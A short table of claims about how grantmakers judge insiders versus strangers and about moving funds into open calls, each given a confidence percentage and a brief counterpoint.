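| Grantmakers judge former mentees and collaborators more accurately than strangers | 80% | With so little feedback, they may not have learned which impressions to trust |
| Independent judges would rate past grants as less successful than the funders do | 75% | Funders who expect many failures may already be harsh judges |
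| Funded insiders do at least as well on average as funded strangers | 65% | Strangers may need a much stronger record to get funded |
| Marginal grants to close friends do worse than marginal grants to strangers | 65% | Conflict-of-interest rules may stop the worst of these grants |
| Replacing networks entirely with open calls would lower returns | 75% | A quick screen followed by close study could make up for the lost knowledge |
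| Moving a tenth of invitation-only money into well-staffed open calls would raise returns | 70% | There may not be enough good reviewers to staff them |
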